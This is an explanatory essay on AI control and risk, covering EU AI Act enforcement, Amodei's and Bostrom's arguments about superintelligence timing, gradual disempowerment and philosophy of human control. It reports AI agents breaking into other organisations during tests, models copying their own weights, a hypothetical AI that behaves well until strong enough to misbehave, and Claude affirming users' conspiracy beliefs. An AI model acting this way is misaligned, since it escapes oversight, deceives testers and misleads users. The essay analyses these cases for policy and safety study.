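A developer has to work out how its model might escape control, test whether the model has the necessary abilities and tendencies, and decide in advance what level of risk it will accept. If the risk is too high, the developer must not simply go ahead, and may have to add safeguards, restrict the model or withdraw it. Outside evaluators normally have to test the model too. After release, the developer must keep monitoring the model, and it has five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including one in which a model copies its own weights to an unauthorized location. The rules are weakest in letting each company set its own threshold for acceptable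 risk, although the Commission can challenge it.

The journalist Joana Soares (2026) reported in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI had signed the Code. Elon Musk's AI company signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta didn't sign.

### What applies in December 2026

Article 14 was due to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed it in a package of amendments known as the AI Omnibus. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that the rules for most high-risk systems now start on 2 December 2027, and those for systems built into regulated products on 2 August 2028. The supermarket therefore has until December 2027 to give its recruiter a stop button, and the maker of an AI system inside a medical device has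 until August 2028 to comply.

| Rules | When they apply |
|---|---|
| Bans on certain uses, such as social scoring | since February 2025 |
| Duties for general-purpose models | since August 2025, with enforcement by the Commission since 2 August 2026 |
| Labels for chatbots and deepfakes | since 2 August 2026 |
| Ban on systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent | since 2 December 2026 |
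| Human oversight of most high-risk systems | from 2 December 2027 |
| Human oversight of high-risk systems in regulated products | from 2 August 2028 |

The Commission can already act on loss of control through its AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models. The Office can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, order changes and impose fines. It can also bar a company from the European market, according to AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026).

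These powers took effect about three weeks after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and just after Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during tests. The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* quotes an official saying both companies told the Commission before they told the public. That is some evidence that the law was already affecting what companies did, though they might have done the same without it.

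The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. The lawyer Andreas Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, and Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* to 29 August. Some covered safety, security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models after release. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published proper summaries of their training data.

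Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) linked the safety requests to the summer's hacks. According to Constantin's *AI must remain under human direction* (2026), Euronews reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the Office found them insufficient and made formal requests. The EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, confirmed that requests had gone to developers of the most advanced models but did not name the companies. One subject of the requests was whether those models run in environments they can't break out of. By mid-October, the Commission was not publicly known to have done more than ask questions.

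### Does the law cover tests?

The summer's incidents happened during tests, and so did one that Google announced in September, in which a Gemini model got into the systems of three companies during a security test, as Joana Soares reported in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (2026). The Act doesn't generally apply to research, testing or development before a model goes on the market. According to Constantin, lawyers say the research exemption puts testing out of the law's reach.

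The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* reports that Brando Benifei, who helped negotiate the Act for Parliament, and three other members agree that the rules leave Europeans unprotected during development. They also complain that the EU has shelved a plan to make it easier to hold AI companies liable for harm. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, replied that the law applies "starting from the testing phase" if a company loses control of a model in a way that affects the EU's internal market.

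The exemption was meant to let researchers experiment without filling in forms for a product that might never exist. That makes sense for a model that stays in the laboratory, but much less for one that has broken into another company's computers. The Commission's case is also stronger if the tested model is already on sale, since the exemption covers only activity before release. But under Regnier's reading, the law would apply to an unreleased model only once control had been lost, so regulators could punish failures but couldn't easily require a company to contain its models properly beforehand.

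The Office has few people to settle such questions. It employs about 125, including staff who work on other parts of the Act, and Benifei says this is nowhere near enough. It also depends on companies and the US government for access to the models it is supposed to examine. After US export control orders, the EU had to wait months to test Anthropic's Mythos, and an EU official admitted that this could happen again.

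## What Dario Amodei and Nick Bostrom hope for from advanced AI, 2024 to 2026

Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, the company whose Mythos model the EU had to wait months to test. He talks a lot about the dangers of AI, and says one of his main reasons is that they are the only obstacle to a very good future, which he described in 2024. In 2026 Nick Bostrom, who had argued in 2014 that a superintelligence would be hard to control, calculated that people should accept a surprisingly high risk to reach that future.

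### Amodei's compressed century

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Amodei imagines the five to ten years after "powerful AI" arrives. It would be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, and could work alone for days or weeks and direct laboratory experiments. Its owner could run millions of copies, each working 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" and writes that it could exist as early as 2026.

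Amodei's most detailed predictions concern biology. He estimates that major discoveries, usually new tools or techniques, come about once a year and drive more than half of the field's progress. A small number of gifted people make these discoveries, often much later than they could have. For example, scientists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could edit genes with it. He therefore guesses that powerful AI could make such discoveries at least ten times as fast, and fit 50 to 100 years of progress into 5 to 10. He expects this to prevent or cure nearly all natural infectious disease, most cancer and most mental illness, and to double the human lifespan to 150 years.

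Amodei doesn't expect this progress to happen overnight, because more intelligence doesn't always help. Cells grow at their own speed, and physicists who lack data can't choose between theories however clever they are. Some systems are too chaotic to predict. Legislation and habits slow change, and nobody can break the laws of physics. He is therefore very sceptical that anyone could achieve a century of progress in one year. He worries less about clinical trials. In his view they are slow mostly because today's drugs barely work, so researchers need huge studies to detect any effect, whereas regulators approved the highly effective COVID vaccines in nine months.

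Amodei is less confident about what happens outside the laboratory. His "dream scenario" for poor countries is economic growth of 20% a year, which would raise incomes about sixfold in a decade and bring sub-Saharan Africa to China's present level. He sees no strong reason to think AI will favour peace or democracy, since it helps governments spread propaganda and spy on people. He wants democracies to get ahead in AI and stay ahead, partly by keeping advanced chips from their adversaries. He expects that AI will eventually do almost everything more cheaply than people can, and he doesn't know how people would then earn a living.

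All of this describes a world in which "everything goes right". The essay mentions AI that doesn't share people's aims only in passing, as a topic for a discussion of risks. That's a fair way to divide up the subject, but it leaves the essay without any reason to expect that everything will go right. Amodei wrote a sequel about the risks in January 2026. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), he worried that governments, technology companies and the public were vastly underestimating what could go wrong, and by September he was calling for a slower pace.

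Some of Amodei's hopes would reduce human control even if the AI were perfectly well-meaning. He considers an economy run by AI systems, which would produce the wealth and decide what to give people, using judgements ultimately derived from human values. He offers this only as a possibility with many problems. People who depended on such a system for their income would find it very hard to take those decisions back, so this would be a passive loss of control.

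### Medicine by late 2026

As of October 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had not fully approved any drug that AI had discovered or designed, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*. The closest was zasocitinib, a psoriasis treatment on which the FDA is due to decide in early 2027. Whether it counts as AI-discovered is disputed, because Nimbus, the company that discovered it, combined machine learning with physics-based simulation, and there is no agreed standard for how much of the work AI must do. One developer abandoned an earlier candidate during the first phase of human trials, and another candidate failed in the second phase.

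PYMNTS's *AI Drug Developers Post Higher Trial Success as Deals Hit $46 Billion* reports that companies built around AI get 45% of their drugs through the second phase of clinical trials, compared with 29% for the whole industry, though the data are limited. About 70% of drugs normally pass the first phase and 25 to 30% the third. If AI improved only the second, the share of drugs that pass all three would rise from about 6% to about 9%. That would help many patients, but it is far less than the acceleration Amodei hopes for. Investors expect much more. Isomorphic Labs, a sister company of Google DeepMind, has raised at least $7.7 billion without testing a drug in people, according to BioSpace's *Summit's rejection, Isomorphic's record $5B raise, obesity and Alzheimer's in the spotlight*.

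None of this refutes Amodei, because his five to ten years begin only when powerful AI exists. AI had come much closer to his description in mathematics and programming. In *Import AI 445* (2026), Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, reported that AI systems were solving proofs at the frontier of mathematics. Axios reported in January that AI did 90% of the programming for Anthropic's products, close to the figure Anthropic later gave for its merged code. Both claims come from interested parties. Still, the difference between fields is what one would expect from Amodei's first limit, because a computer can check many programs and some proofs quickly, while the third phase of a drug trial takes one to four years.

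### Bostrom compares superintelligence to surgery

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, thinks building a superintelligence is more like risky heart surgery for a patient who will die without it than like Russian roulette, the comparison critics of AI companies sometimes make. About 170,000 people die every day, and everyone now alive will die too unless medicine changes enormously, so Bostrom answers Yudkowsky and Soares that one could equally say that if nobody builds it, everyone dies.

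He starts with a choice between building a superintelligence now and never building one. Suppose people can expect L₀ more years of life without it and L₁ more years if it goes well, and let *x* be the chance that it kills everyone at once. Building it then gives them an average of (1 − *x*) × L₁ years, so it raises their life expectancy if

(1 − *x*) × L₁ > L₀, which means *x* < 1 − L₀/L₁

Bostrom sets L₀ at 40 years, which is roughly global life expectancy minus the age of a typical person. For L₁, he supposes that medicine could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old in a rich country, whose annual chance of dying is about 0.07%. At that rate, people would live about another 1,400 years on average, and most would eventually die from accidents or similar causes. The break-even risk is 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%.

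This result depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure. If a superintelligence gave people only 20 extra years, the break-even risk would be 1 − 40/60, or 33%. With Amodei's lifespan of 150, a typical person of about 30 would have 120 years left, and the break-even risk would be 1 − 40/120, or 67%.

Many people would refuse such a gamble even if they accepted the numbers. Bostrom notes that few would toss a coin to decide between doubling their remaining life and dying immediately. He accounts for this by valuing each extra year slightly less than the one before, but with a rate of decline taken from health economics, the break-even risk falls only to about 93%.

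### A high break-even risk doesn't mean building now

The 97% figure compares building now with never building, but people could also build later, when it might be safer. An invented example shows how much difference this makes. Suppose the risk is 20% today and 1% of people die each year from other causes. If developers go ahead now, 80% of people can expect to reach the long life on the other side. If they wait a year, 99% will still be alive, and those people will face a lower risk, *r*. Ignoring the value of the year itself, which is tiny next to 1,400, waiting is better if

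0.99 × (1 − *r*) > 0.80

This is true if *r* is below about 19.2%. A year's delay is therefore worthwhile if it lowers the risk from 20% by more than about 0.8 percentage points, even though 20% is far below the break-even risk of 97%.

Bostrom assumes a constant death rate of 2.5% a year because it gives people an average of 40 more years to live. At that rate, the year's delay would have to cut the risk by about 2 percentage points. But 170,000 deaths a day is only about 0.75% of the world's population a year, since most people are not yet old. His model therefore seems to overstate the deaths during a short delay by about three times, although the gap narrows over several decades as the people now alive grow old.

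To find the best delay, he assumes that the risk falls by a constant proportion each year. The waiting time that gives people the longest expected life is then

*t* = (1/*s*) × ln[*p*(m₀ + *s*)/(m₀ − m₁)]

Here *p* is the starting risk, m₀ is the death rate now (1/40) and m₁ the rate afterwards (1/1,400). The speed of safety progress is *s*, which equals −ln(1 − *g*) if the risk falls by a fraction *g* each year. If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, waiting doesn't pay at all. The formula gives these delays:

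| Yearly fall in the risk | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% | Starting risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (for example, from 20% to 19.8%) | build now | build now | 14 years |
| 10% | 8 months | 9 years | 14 years |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

If safety research is making almost no progress, people gain little by waiting for it, and if it is moving very fast, they don't need to wait long. Delays are longest when the risk is high and falls slowly.

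Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest just after developers have a system they could release, because they can then study that system and even get its help. In his more detailed models, the best plan is usually to reach that point quickly and then pause for some months or a few years. He calls this "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The pause could be hard to arrange, since he says the leading developers are only a few months apart. A company that paused for longer would lose its lead unless its rivals paused too. He also warns that a badly designed pause could move the work to military projects or less careful countries.

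The advice also relies on researchers learning something during the pause. In one of the models, a system with a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe fails each safety test half the time, so repeated tests would soon expose most of the worst systems. But the AI that Bostrom described in 2014, which behaves well until it is strong enough to misbehave, would pass every test. If such systems are likely, a pause for testing improves safety much less than the model predicts, and might even persuade people to go ahead with a dangerous system.

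### What the calculation leaves out

Bostrom counts only people alive now. Extinction would also prevent the lives of everyone who might have been born later, and those people lose very little from a delay as long as humanity survives it. Suppose some other catastrophe has a 0.1% chance of ending humanity each year. For someone who cares only about humanity's survival, a year's delay is worthwhile if it cuts the 20% risk by more than about 0.08 percentage points, a tenth of the figure in the earlier example. This doesn't justify waiting for ever. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, took humanity's point of view and was surprised by how easily it could be rational to accept a risk of a few per cent. He added that people who cared only about their own survival should gamble more.

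In the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom said he would not argue that counting only existing people is the correct view, or the one he would endorse all things considered. He also writes in the paper that the analysis alone doesn't support any particular policy. Clark's summary, "Superintelligence could save and extend lives, so we should go for it", is a stronger claim than Bostrom made. A defender of counting only existing people could still say that governments rarely give much weight to people who may live thousands of years from now.

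Consent is a harder problem for the comparison with surgery. A patient can refuse an operation, but nobody could opt out of superintelligence, and people's interests differ sharply. A healthy 20-year-old, with a 0.07% chance of dying in the next year, gains from a year's delay if it cuts the 20% risk by 0.06 percentage points. Someone with a 20% chance of dying that year would only break even if the delay removed the risk completely. Bostrom accepts that the old, the sick and the poor have reason to want superintelligence sooner than people who are young and comfortable. He adds that a policy giving extra weight to the worst off would probably favour moving faster. Delay would also be imposed on dying people without their consent. This is a good reason to give the public a say in the decision rather than leave it to whichever company gets there first.

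The calculation also gives very little weight to anything except length of life. Bostrom lets the quality of life vary, but even if a year after superintelligence were worth only a tenth of a year now, perhaps because people no longer had any say in how they lived, the break-even risk would still be 71%. In the simple model, only death counts as failure. Bostrom also suggests that people could accept a superintelligence that was certain to be misaligned, since it might not kill everyone. Anyone who values human control for its own sake will find this hard to agree with.

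People also want their children to live well and the world to carry on after them. In the same discussion, Bostrom replied that caring about one's children is a reason to wait, while caring about one's parents is a reason to hurry. He thought the wish for the world to continue belonged in a separate analysis, which he had not done.

### Looking for the benefits without superintelligence

Many people who want the same medical advances think that AI can deliver them without becoming superintelligent. On 22 October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the open letter of 2015, published the *Statement on Superintelligence*. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers will do it safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". Its introduction says that AI tools "may bring unprecedented health and prosperity".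 AFP counted more than 700 signatories at the launch, including Geoffrey Hinton, Prince Harry and Steve Bannon (*Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest*, 2025). The total later passed 71,000.

The institute also published a poll of Americans. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) reports that 64% thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, and only 5% supported the current unregulated development. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, concluded that 95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence, which goes too far if he counted everyone who didn't choose the status quo as an opponent. The institute's executive director, Anthony Aguirre, said that nobody developing these systems had been "asking humanity if this is OK".

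The statement conflicts with Bostrom's advice mainly over when to stop. The signatories want to stop before anyone develops a superintelligence, but Bostrom thinks researchers will learn most about safety once they have a system ready to release. He also fears that a temporary ban could become permanent, and the statement sets no end date. Stuart Russell, who signed the statement, called it a demand for adequate safety measures, not a ban in the usual sense. Whether it would amount to a ban in practice depends on whether scientists could ever agree that a system is safe before anyone builds it.

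Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, wants to redefine "superintelligence". *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (Suleyman, 2025) proposes systems that far exceed people in particular fields, such as medicine or clean energy, but have limited autonomy and stay under human control. He told Albergotti (2025), in *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge*, that accelerating at all costs would be "a crazy suicide mission". His best evidence is a Microsoft system that correctly diagnosed 85% of the difficult cases a medical journal sets for its readers, while doctors diagnosed about 20% at most. That is impressive, but the journal picks unusual cases, and solving them on paper doesn't show that ordinary patients would do better.

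Suleyman admits that nobody he has met can say how to guarantee the safety of a system designed to keep getting smarter than people. He hopes that narrower systems will be easier to contain. He recognizes that less scrupulous companies might move faster, and says that only cooperation between companies and governments could prevent this. A contributor to the LessWrong discussion of *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* expected some readers to accuse Suleyman of using safety as publicity, but thought the essay was an honest attempt to deal with the problem.

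It isn't clear how many of the hoped-for medical advances narrow systems could provide. AlphaFold, a narrow system that predicts the shapes of proteins, won its creators a Nobel Prize. Amodei admires it, but he expects most of the acceleration to come from AI that does everything a biologist does, including choosing experiments and telling people to run them. Such an AI would need much of the autonomy that Suleyman wants to limit. If Amodei is right, people who refused to build it might wait decades longer for some cures.

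But even partial success with narrow systems would strengthen the case for waiting. Bostrom calculates that if people became confident of slowing age-related decline by 90% within five years, it might make sense to put off superintelligence for 50 years. No more people would then die during that wait than during a ten-year wait now. He doubts that AI will reduce death rates so quickly, because new treatments must go through long trials and then reach people around the world. The record of AI-designed drugs so far partly supports his doubt.

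## Gradual disempowerment and the question of what control is for

Amodei mentioned only in passing an economy in which AI systems decide what people receive. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) treat such dependence as a main danger. They argue that people could permanently lose their influence over the economy, culture and government even if AI improves slowly and no AI system rebels. This would be passive loss of control on the scale of a civilisation, and somebody might have wanted each step towards it.

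### Why institutions serve people

Kulveit and colleagues start by claiming that economies, cultures and states give people much of what they want, though far from perfectly. People secure this partly on purpose, by voting, striking, boycotting companies and choosing what to buy. But institutions also need people to function. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence matters more, and is easier to overlook because nobody has ever seen an economy or a state without it.

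Someone in a city can buy a cup of coffee because farmers, lorry drivers and baristas want wages, and she can pay for it because somebody wants her work. In the United States, pay for labour has been about 60% of economic output for over a century. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, which gives even a selfish government a reason to educate its citizens and keep them fairly content. A dictator needs police officers who will obey him. Ideas have needed people to spread them, so an ideology that ruined its believers tended to die out with them.

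These ties weaken if AI does the work better or more cheaply, because competition then pushes companies and governments to use it. Students have less reason to train as accountants if they expect AI to do the accounting, and the resulting shortage of accountants gives companies another reason to use AI.

Culture could also depend less on people. In 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes behaved like a moody and occasionally hostile character called Sydney. Users posted their conversations with it online, and the posts became training data. Models from other companies can now adopt the same character after a few lines of prompting. Sydney did little harm, but Kulveit and colleagues see it as an early example of a cultural pattern that spreads partly because machines reproduce it easily.

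A healthy institution may correct a failing one, as when a government regulates an industry, but the failing one can also influence the healthy one. The tobacco industry spent decades using its money to change both laws and public attitudes. A remedy can also move the problem elsewhere. If a government supports everyone who has lost a job to AI, people come to depend on the government just as it stops depending on them.

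In the milder outcome, which Kulveit and colleagues call *relative disempowerment*, people may be richer than ever but have less and less say in what happens. They compare this to many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose art and traditions have in some ways flourished with modern tools, but who remain marginal in the countries where they live. In *absolute disempowerment*, people struggle to meet basic needs, perhaps because businesses run by AI outbid them for land and energy. Kulveit and colleagues think this could plausibly end in human extinction. They quote the researcher Andrew Critch, who personally estimates a 50% chance of extinction through a gradual handover.

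*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) identifies uninterrupted technological progress as an assumption that accounts of gradual disempowerment share. If AI stopped improving while companies and governments still needed people for much of their work, people would keep much of their bargaining power.

### A state that lives on AI revenue

Suppose a government raises 100 billion a year, 80 billion of it from taxes on people's wages and spending. Thirty years later, it still raises 100 billion, but 80 billion comes from three AI companies and 20 billion from people.

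At the start, a month-long general strike would have cost the government about 6.7 billion in lost taxes, but now it would cost about 1.7 billion. If one of the three companies moved abroad, the government would lose roughly 27 billion, so ministers have good reason to listen to the company first.

The finance ministry's reasons for helping people have changed too. A training scheme that cost 1 billion and raised people's earnings by 3 billion used to pay for itself, because the government collected 40% of the increase, or 1.2 billion, in tax. Now that AI does most of the work, the same scheme raises earnings by only 0.5 billion and brings in 0.2 billion in tax. Voters may still want the scheme, but the ministry no longer has a financial reason to fund it.

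Nobody in this country had to plan this. People were glad to pay less tax, and the government may send them generous payments and hold honest elections. But it can cut those payments, whereas it had no such control over the wages private employers used to pay.

Kulveit and colleagues compare such a country to a *rentier state*, which gets much of its income from resources such as oil and depends less on its citizens. Where the government doesn't need to tax its citizens, they take less part in politics, and rulers can use this income to keep the army and the elite loyal.

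The comparison is imperfect and in some ways understates the danger. An oil state still needs human soldiers, police and officials, who can refuse orders, but AI might replace many of them too. An oil state also sells to economies that depend on human work, and none of these would remain if AI replaced workers everywhere.

But the source of a government's money doesn't determine how it behaves. Norway was already an established democracy when it found oil in the North Sea in 1969, and it has remained one while continuing to tax its citizens heavily. A country that expected AI revenue could likewise decide in advance who should own it and how much tax to keep collecting from its citizens.

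Oil states are also among the few pieces of historical evidence in the argument. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment* praised the paper's use of them, but wanted more concrete scenarios and more historical evidence.

### What conversations with Claude can show

The largest study of disempowerment so far looks at individuals. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from about a week in December 2025. Anthropic led the study, and two of the researchers had also worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*.

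They counted a person as disempowered in a situation to the extent that her beliefs were false, her judgements of what matters were not really her own, or her actions went against her values. In their example, someone who wants to protect a forest but is short of time asks an AI to write her comment to the planning authorities. If the comment doesn't express her view, she has been disempowered even though she still understands the issue and cares about it.

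A transcript seldom shows what someone truly values, so the researchers mostly measured the *potential* for disempowerment. One Claude model filtered out clearly irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and another rated the rest on a four-step scale from none to severe.

About 1 in 1,300 conversations (0.076%) had severe potential to distort the user's beliefs. In some of these, Claude assured people that their families or the government were conspiring against them. Severe cases in which users handed over moral judgements or personal decisions were rarer. A chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would, at the 0.076% rate, have about 76,000 with severe potential to distort beliefs.

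About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for disempowerment, compared with less than 1% of those about software. Some users asked Claude to script whole courtships, including the emojis and how many hours to wait before replying.

The researchers also looked for signs of actual harm. Users seemed to have adopted false beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and to have acted against their own values in 0.018%, for instance by sending a message that Claude had drafted and then regretting it. The true rates may well be higher, because people who regret a message don't necessarily tell the chatbot.

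In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, potential disempowerment became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues couldn't say why, though the kind of person who leaves ratings may have changed. Users were more likely than average to give a thumbs up to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment. But approval was well below average when there were signs that users had acted against their own values.

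These figures are rough, and the researchers warn against treating them as precise. Anthropic used its own models to judge its own product, and the check against human raters was lenient. More than 95% of the model's ratings fell within one step of the human rating on a four-step scale, but a rating of "mild" would meet that standard whether the human chose "none", "mild" or "moderate".

The study offers only limited support for the claim about institutions. A government could stop needing people who still make every decision by their own values, or depend completely on workers who ask a chatbot what to text their partners. Sharma and colleagues suggest a connection: people who work with AI may outcompete those who don't, and if their joint work expresses human values less well, the economy and culture will gradually express those values less well too. That is plausible, but the study didn't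 observe anyone at work or compare what people produced with and without AI.

The ratings are more useful as evidence about whether people would resist. They suggest that many users like handing over decisions, at least at first, so a company that trained its models to earn a thumbs up might make the problem worse. The researchers also tested the kind of model used to score answers during training. On 360 prompts designed to bring out disempowering answers, it neither encouraged nor discouraged such answers much.

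Kulveit and colleagues propose testing the larger claim by measuring such things as labour's share of the economy and the fraction of major company decisions that AI makes. Labour's share in the United States had long been stable when they wrote, so by that measure little disempowerment had occurred.

### Earlier automation, legal rights and honest advice

People have feared machines taking their work before, and earlier automation generally left them better off. Kulveit and colleagues reply that looms and calculators took over particular tasks and left people free to do others, whereas AI may eventually do the other tasks as well. In their simple model, wages rise at first and collapse before AI has taken over everything. If that is right, good early wages wouldn't show that people were safe. But the argument is also hard to test in time, because both sides expect the same early evidence,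 and Bostrom's treacherous turn is hard to test for a similar reason.

A critic of the argument, in *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, accepts that people may stop earning wages but doesn't think humanity would lose its wealth. People own the companies, so they would receive the profits, and AI could invest the money for them. If AI systems somehow earned wages, governments could take more than half in tax and give it to citizens. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability for AI agents, adds that people will still be able to elect representatives and regulate AI.

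But ownership helps only those who own something, and the critic grants that power might become concentrated among a few owners, executives and officials. Even the owners might lose that power. Kulveit and colleagues mention the English landed aristocracy, which was powerful at the start of the industrial revolution but lost power to entrepreneurs. An owner who needs AI to manage her investments and an AI-run court to enforce her rights may find those rights hard to defend.

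*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) similarly argues that voters could keep the vote but lose actual power, because institutions would come to treat human judgement as an expensive bottleneck. In the country that depends on AI revenue, voters could elect a new government, but it would face the same budget and the same three companies. It could nationalise the companies, but only if the police and officials, whether human or AI, carried out the order.

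If power ended up with a few owners and officials, people would still control AI by the usual definition, since somebody could switch it off. Most people might not notice much difference between this and a loss of human control. But the remedy would differ, because laws about ownership and competition can do more about powerful people than about systems that nobody controls.

The critic also argues that aligned AI systems would warn leaders before it was too late. Only a few governments and companies would need to cooperate, and they would deal with each other repeatedly, which makes cooperation easier.

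Suppose two rival countries decide each year whether to keep people in charge of important decisions or hand those decisions to AI. If both keep people in charge, each gains 3 points. If both hand the decisions over, each gains 2. If only one does, it gains 5 and the other gains nothing. In a single year, each country does better by handing the decisions over, whatever the other does, even though both would gain more if neither did than if both did.

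But if the decision comes up every year, a country that breaks an agreement gains 5 once and then only 2 a year, because its rival does the same from then on. Let *d* be how much a country values next year's gains compared with this year's. Keeping the agreement is better if

3/(1 − *d*) > 5 + 2*d*/(1 − *d*), which means *d* > 2/3

Leaders who value next year's benefits at 90% of this year's would therefore keep the agreement. It would break down if a year's lead let one country dominate the other permanently, or if neither could tell what the other was doing. Honest advice would help leaders understand the danger, but it wouldn't solve either problem.

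People must also want honest advice. The critic describes a world where customers increasingly choose AI systems that play down how much control people are losing, because the truth makes them uncomfortable. The thumbs-up ratings that Sharma and colleagues studied make this easier to believe. Still, the critic guesses that everyone losing power despite aligned AI is only a tenth as likely as either an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

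The critic adds that a slow problem gives people time to understand it and respond, so much of the work can safely wait. That is a good reason not to panic, but people may be losing bargaining power while they wait. In the country described above, the month-long strike cost the government four times as much before the AI companies took over the budget as it did afterward.

### What have people lost if they get what they want?

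Handing decisions to AI might not be bad. People are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, as the critic says, and aligned AI might make better decisions. If the citizens of the country that lives on AI revenue are healthier, safer and richer than their grandparents, and say they are happy, it isn't obvious what they have lost.

They have lost some security, because if the payments stopped, they would have little power to restore them. But that reason for concern would disappear if someone could guarantee that the AI would always serve them well.

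The citizens may also have lost part of their ability to decide what they want, which Chin and colleagues count as part of control. If AI systems choose the news, teach children and draft the options that voters consider, the citizens may be satisfied partly because the systems have taught them to be. But this objection can't apply to all influence, because culture has always shaped what people want, as Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge, and nobody chooses their first values free of influence.

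In *A new control problem?*, the philosopher Sven Nyholm (2022) observes that people who write about losing control of AI usually value control because it keeps people safe. He thinks some kinds of control may also be good in themselves, above all self-control, which the Stoics considered part of virtue and Kant part of a person's inner worth. He also cites the philosopher Martha Nussbaum, who counts control over one's environment among the essential parts of a good life. For her, this includes taking part in politics and having the right to work and own property.

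On Nussbaum's view, the contented citizens have lost something important even if they never miss it. Someone who thinks only happiness matters would disagree, and no experiment could settle the question. But most people would probably object if a kind, competent stranger took over their finances, career and marriage without asking, even if everything then went well.

Nyholm suggests that controlling an AI system can be a form of self-control. If the system pursues its user's goals, the user may be acting through it, much as she acts through her own hands. Losing control of it would then be a little like getting drunk and losing control of a car. He applies the same idea to organisations, such as an army that shows a kind of collective self-control by keeping its AI weapons under control.

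But it matters whose self-control this is. A government with perfect control over its AI systems might show admirable self-control as an organisation while its citizens had no control over it.

### Control over humanlike machines

Some kinds of control are bad in themselves. Nyholm's clearest example is one adult controlling another, with slavery as the extreme case. Wiener had compared learning machines to slaves, partly to show that their masters might lose control. Nyholm also worries about the masters keeping control.

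He doubts that robots will ever have minds like ours, but he thinks a humanlike robot can still symbolise a person. When Elon Musk presented Tesla's planned robot in 2021, he said that people could overpower it or run away from it. That seems sensible for a faceless machine, but would be more disturbing if the robot looked and behaved like a woman and its owner wanted it to obey him completely.

Nyholm says humanlike robots create a *control dilemma*, because giving up control over them might be dangerous, while keeping control would symbolize something immoral. He recommends not making robots humanlike without a strong reason. If they are made anyway, people could control them in a way that shows distaste for doing so.

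Something like this already happens with chatbots. While looking for people who treated Claude as their master, Sharma and colleagues found users who made Claude call them "Master" and follow a script. The researchers suggest this might inflate a user's sense of authority, but they had no evidence about whether such users went on to treat other people worse.

The philosopher Daniela Vacek replied to Nyholm in 2023 that people should want considerable control over AI, as Chin and colleagues note, but not complete control. A machine would be of little use if its owner had to dictate its every movement. Vacek also denies that controlling another person is always wrong. A teacher may stop a pupil from cheating, and the head of a research project may insist that the team meets its goals, but neither may choose those people's friends or religion. Similarly, the owner of a care robot could make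 sure it was safe and did its job without being entitled to do whatever he liked with it.

This is a good answer to the worry about complete control, but the comparison with employees leaves out consent. An employee has agreed to take instructions and can resign, while a robot can do neither. If robots have no minds, as Nyholm believes, controlling them without consent doesn't wrong them, and the remaining concern is what their treatment expresses or encourages. That seems a good reason to give a robot a less human face, but not to remove its off switch.

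### Meaningful human control and meta-values

The engineering ethicist Ibo van de Poel calls for a different kind of limited control. In *AI, Control and Unintended Consequences* (2023), he argues that AI systems are especially likely to surprise their makers because they can keep adapting after release. He considers it unrealistic to expect AI to surpass people and take over in the foreseeable future, but he thinks systems could drift from the values their designers gave them.

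He borrows the idea of *meaningful human control* from debates about military drones. There it means that people, with adequate information and time to think, should make the final decision to kill. Van de Poel applies it to the way an AI system changes over its lifetime. He wants designers to build in *meta-values*, which limit how the system may develop:

- reversibility, so that people can return it to an earlier state
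- adaptability, so that they can change it
- transparency, so that they can find out how and why it changed
- accountability for those changes.

Suppose a tax office uses an AI system that learns whom to audit. Fairness, an ordinary value for such a system, requires, for instance, that it not single out poor districts. If it starts doing so anyway, transparency lets officials find out when and why, and reversibility lets them restore last year's version.

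Van de Poel would design the system so that it cannot lose the meta-values as it develops. He leaves fairness and avoiding harm off the list because people's understanding of them depends on context and changes over time. He also opposes giving AI systems the moral judgement to police themselves, because nobody knows how to do this well and the added complexity could produce more surprises.

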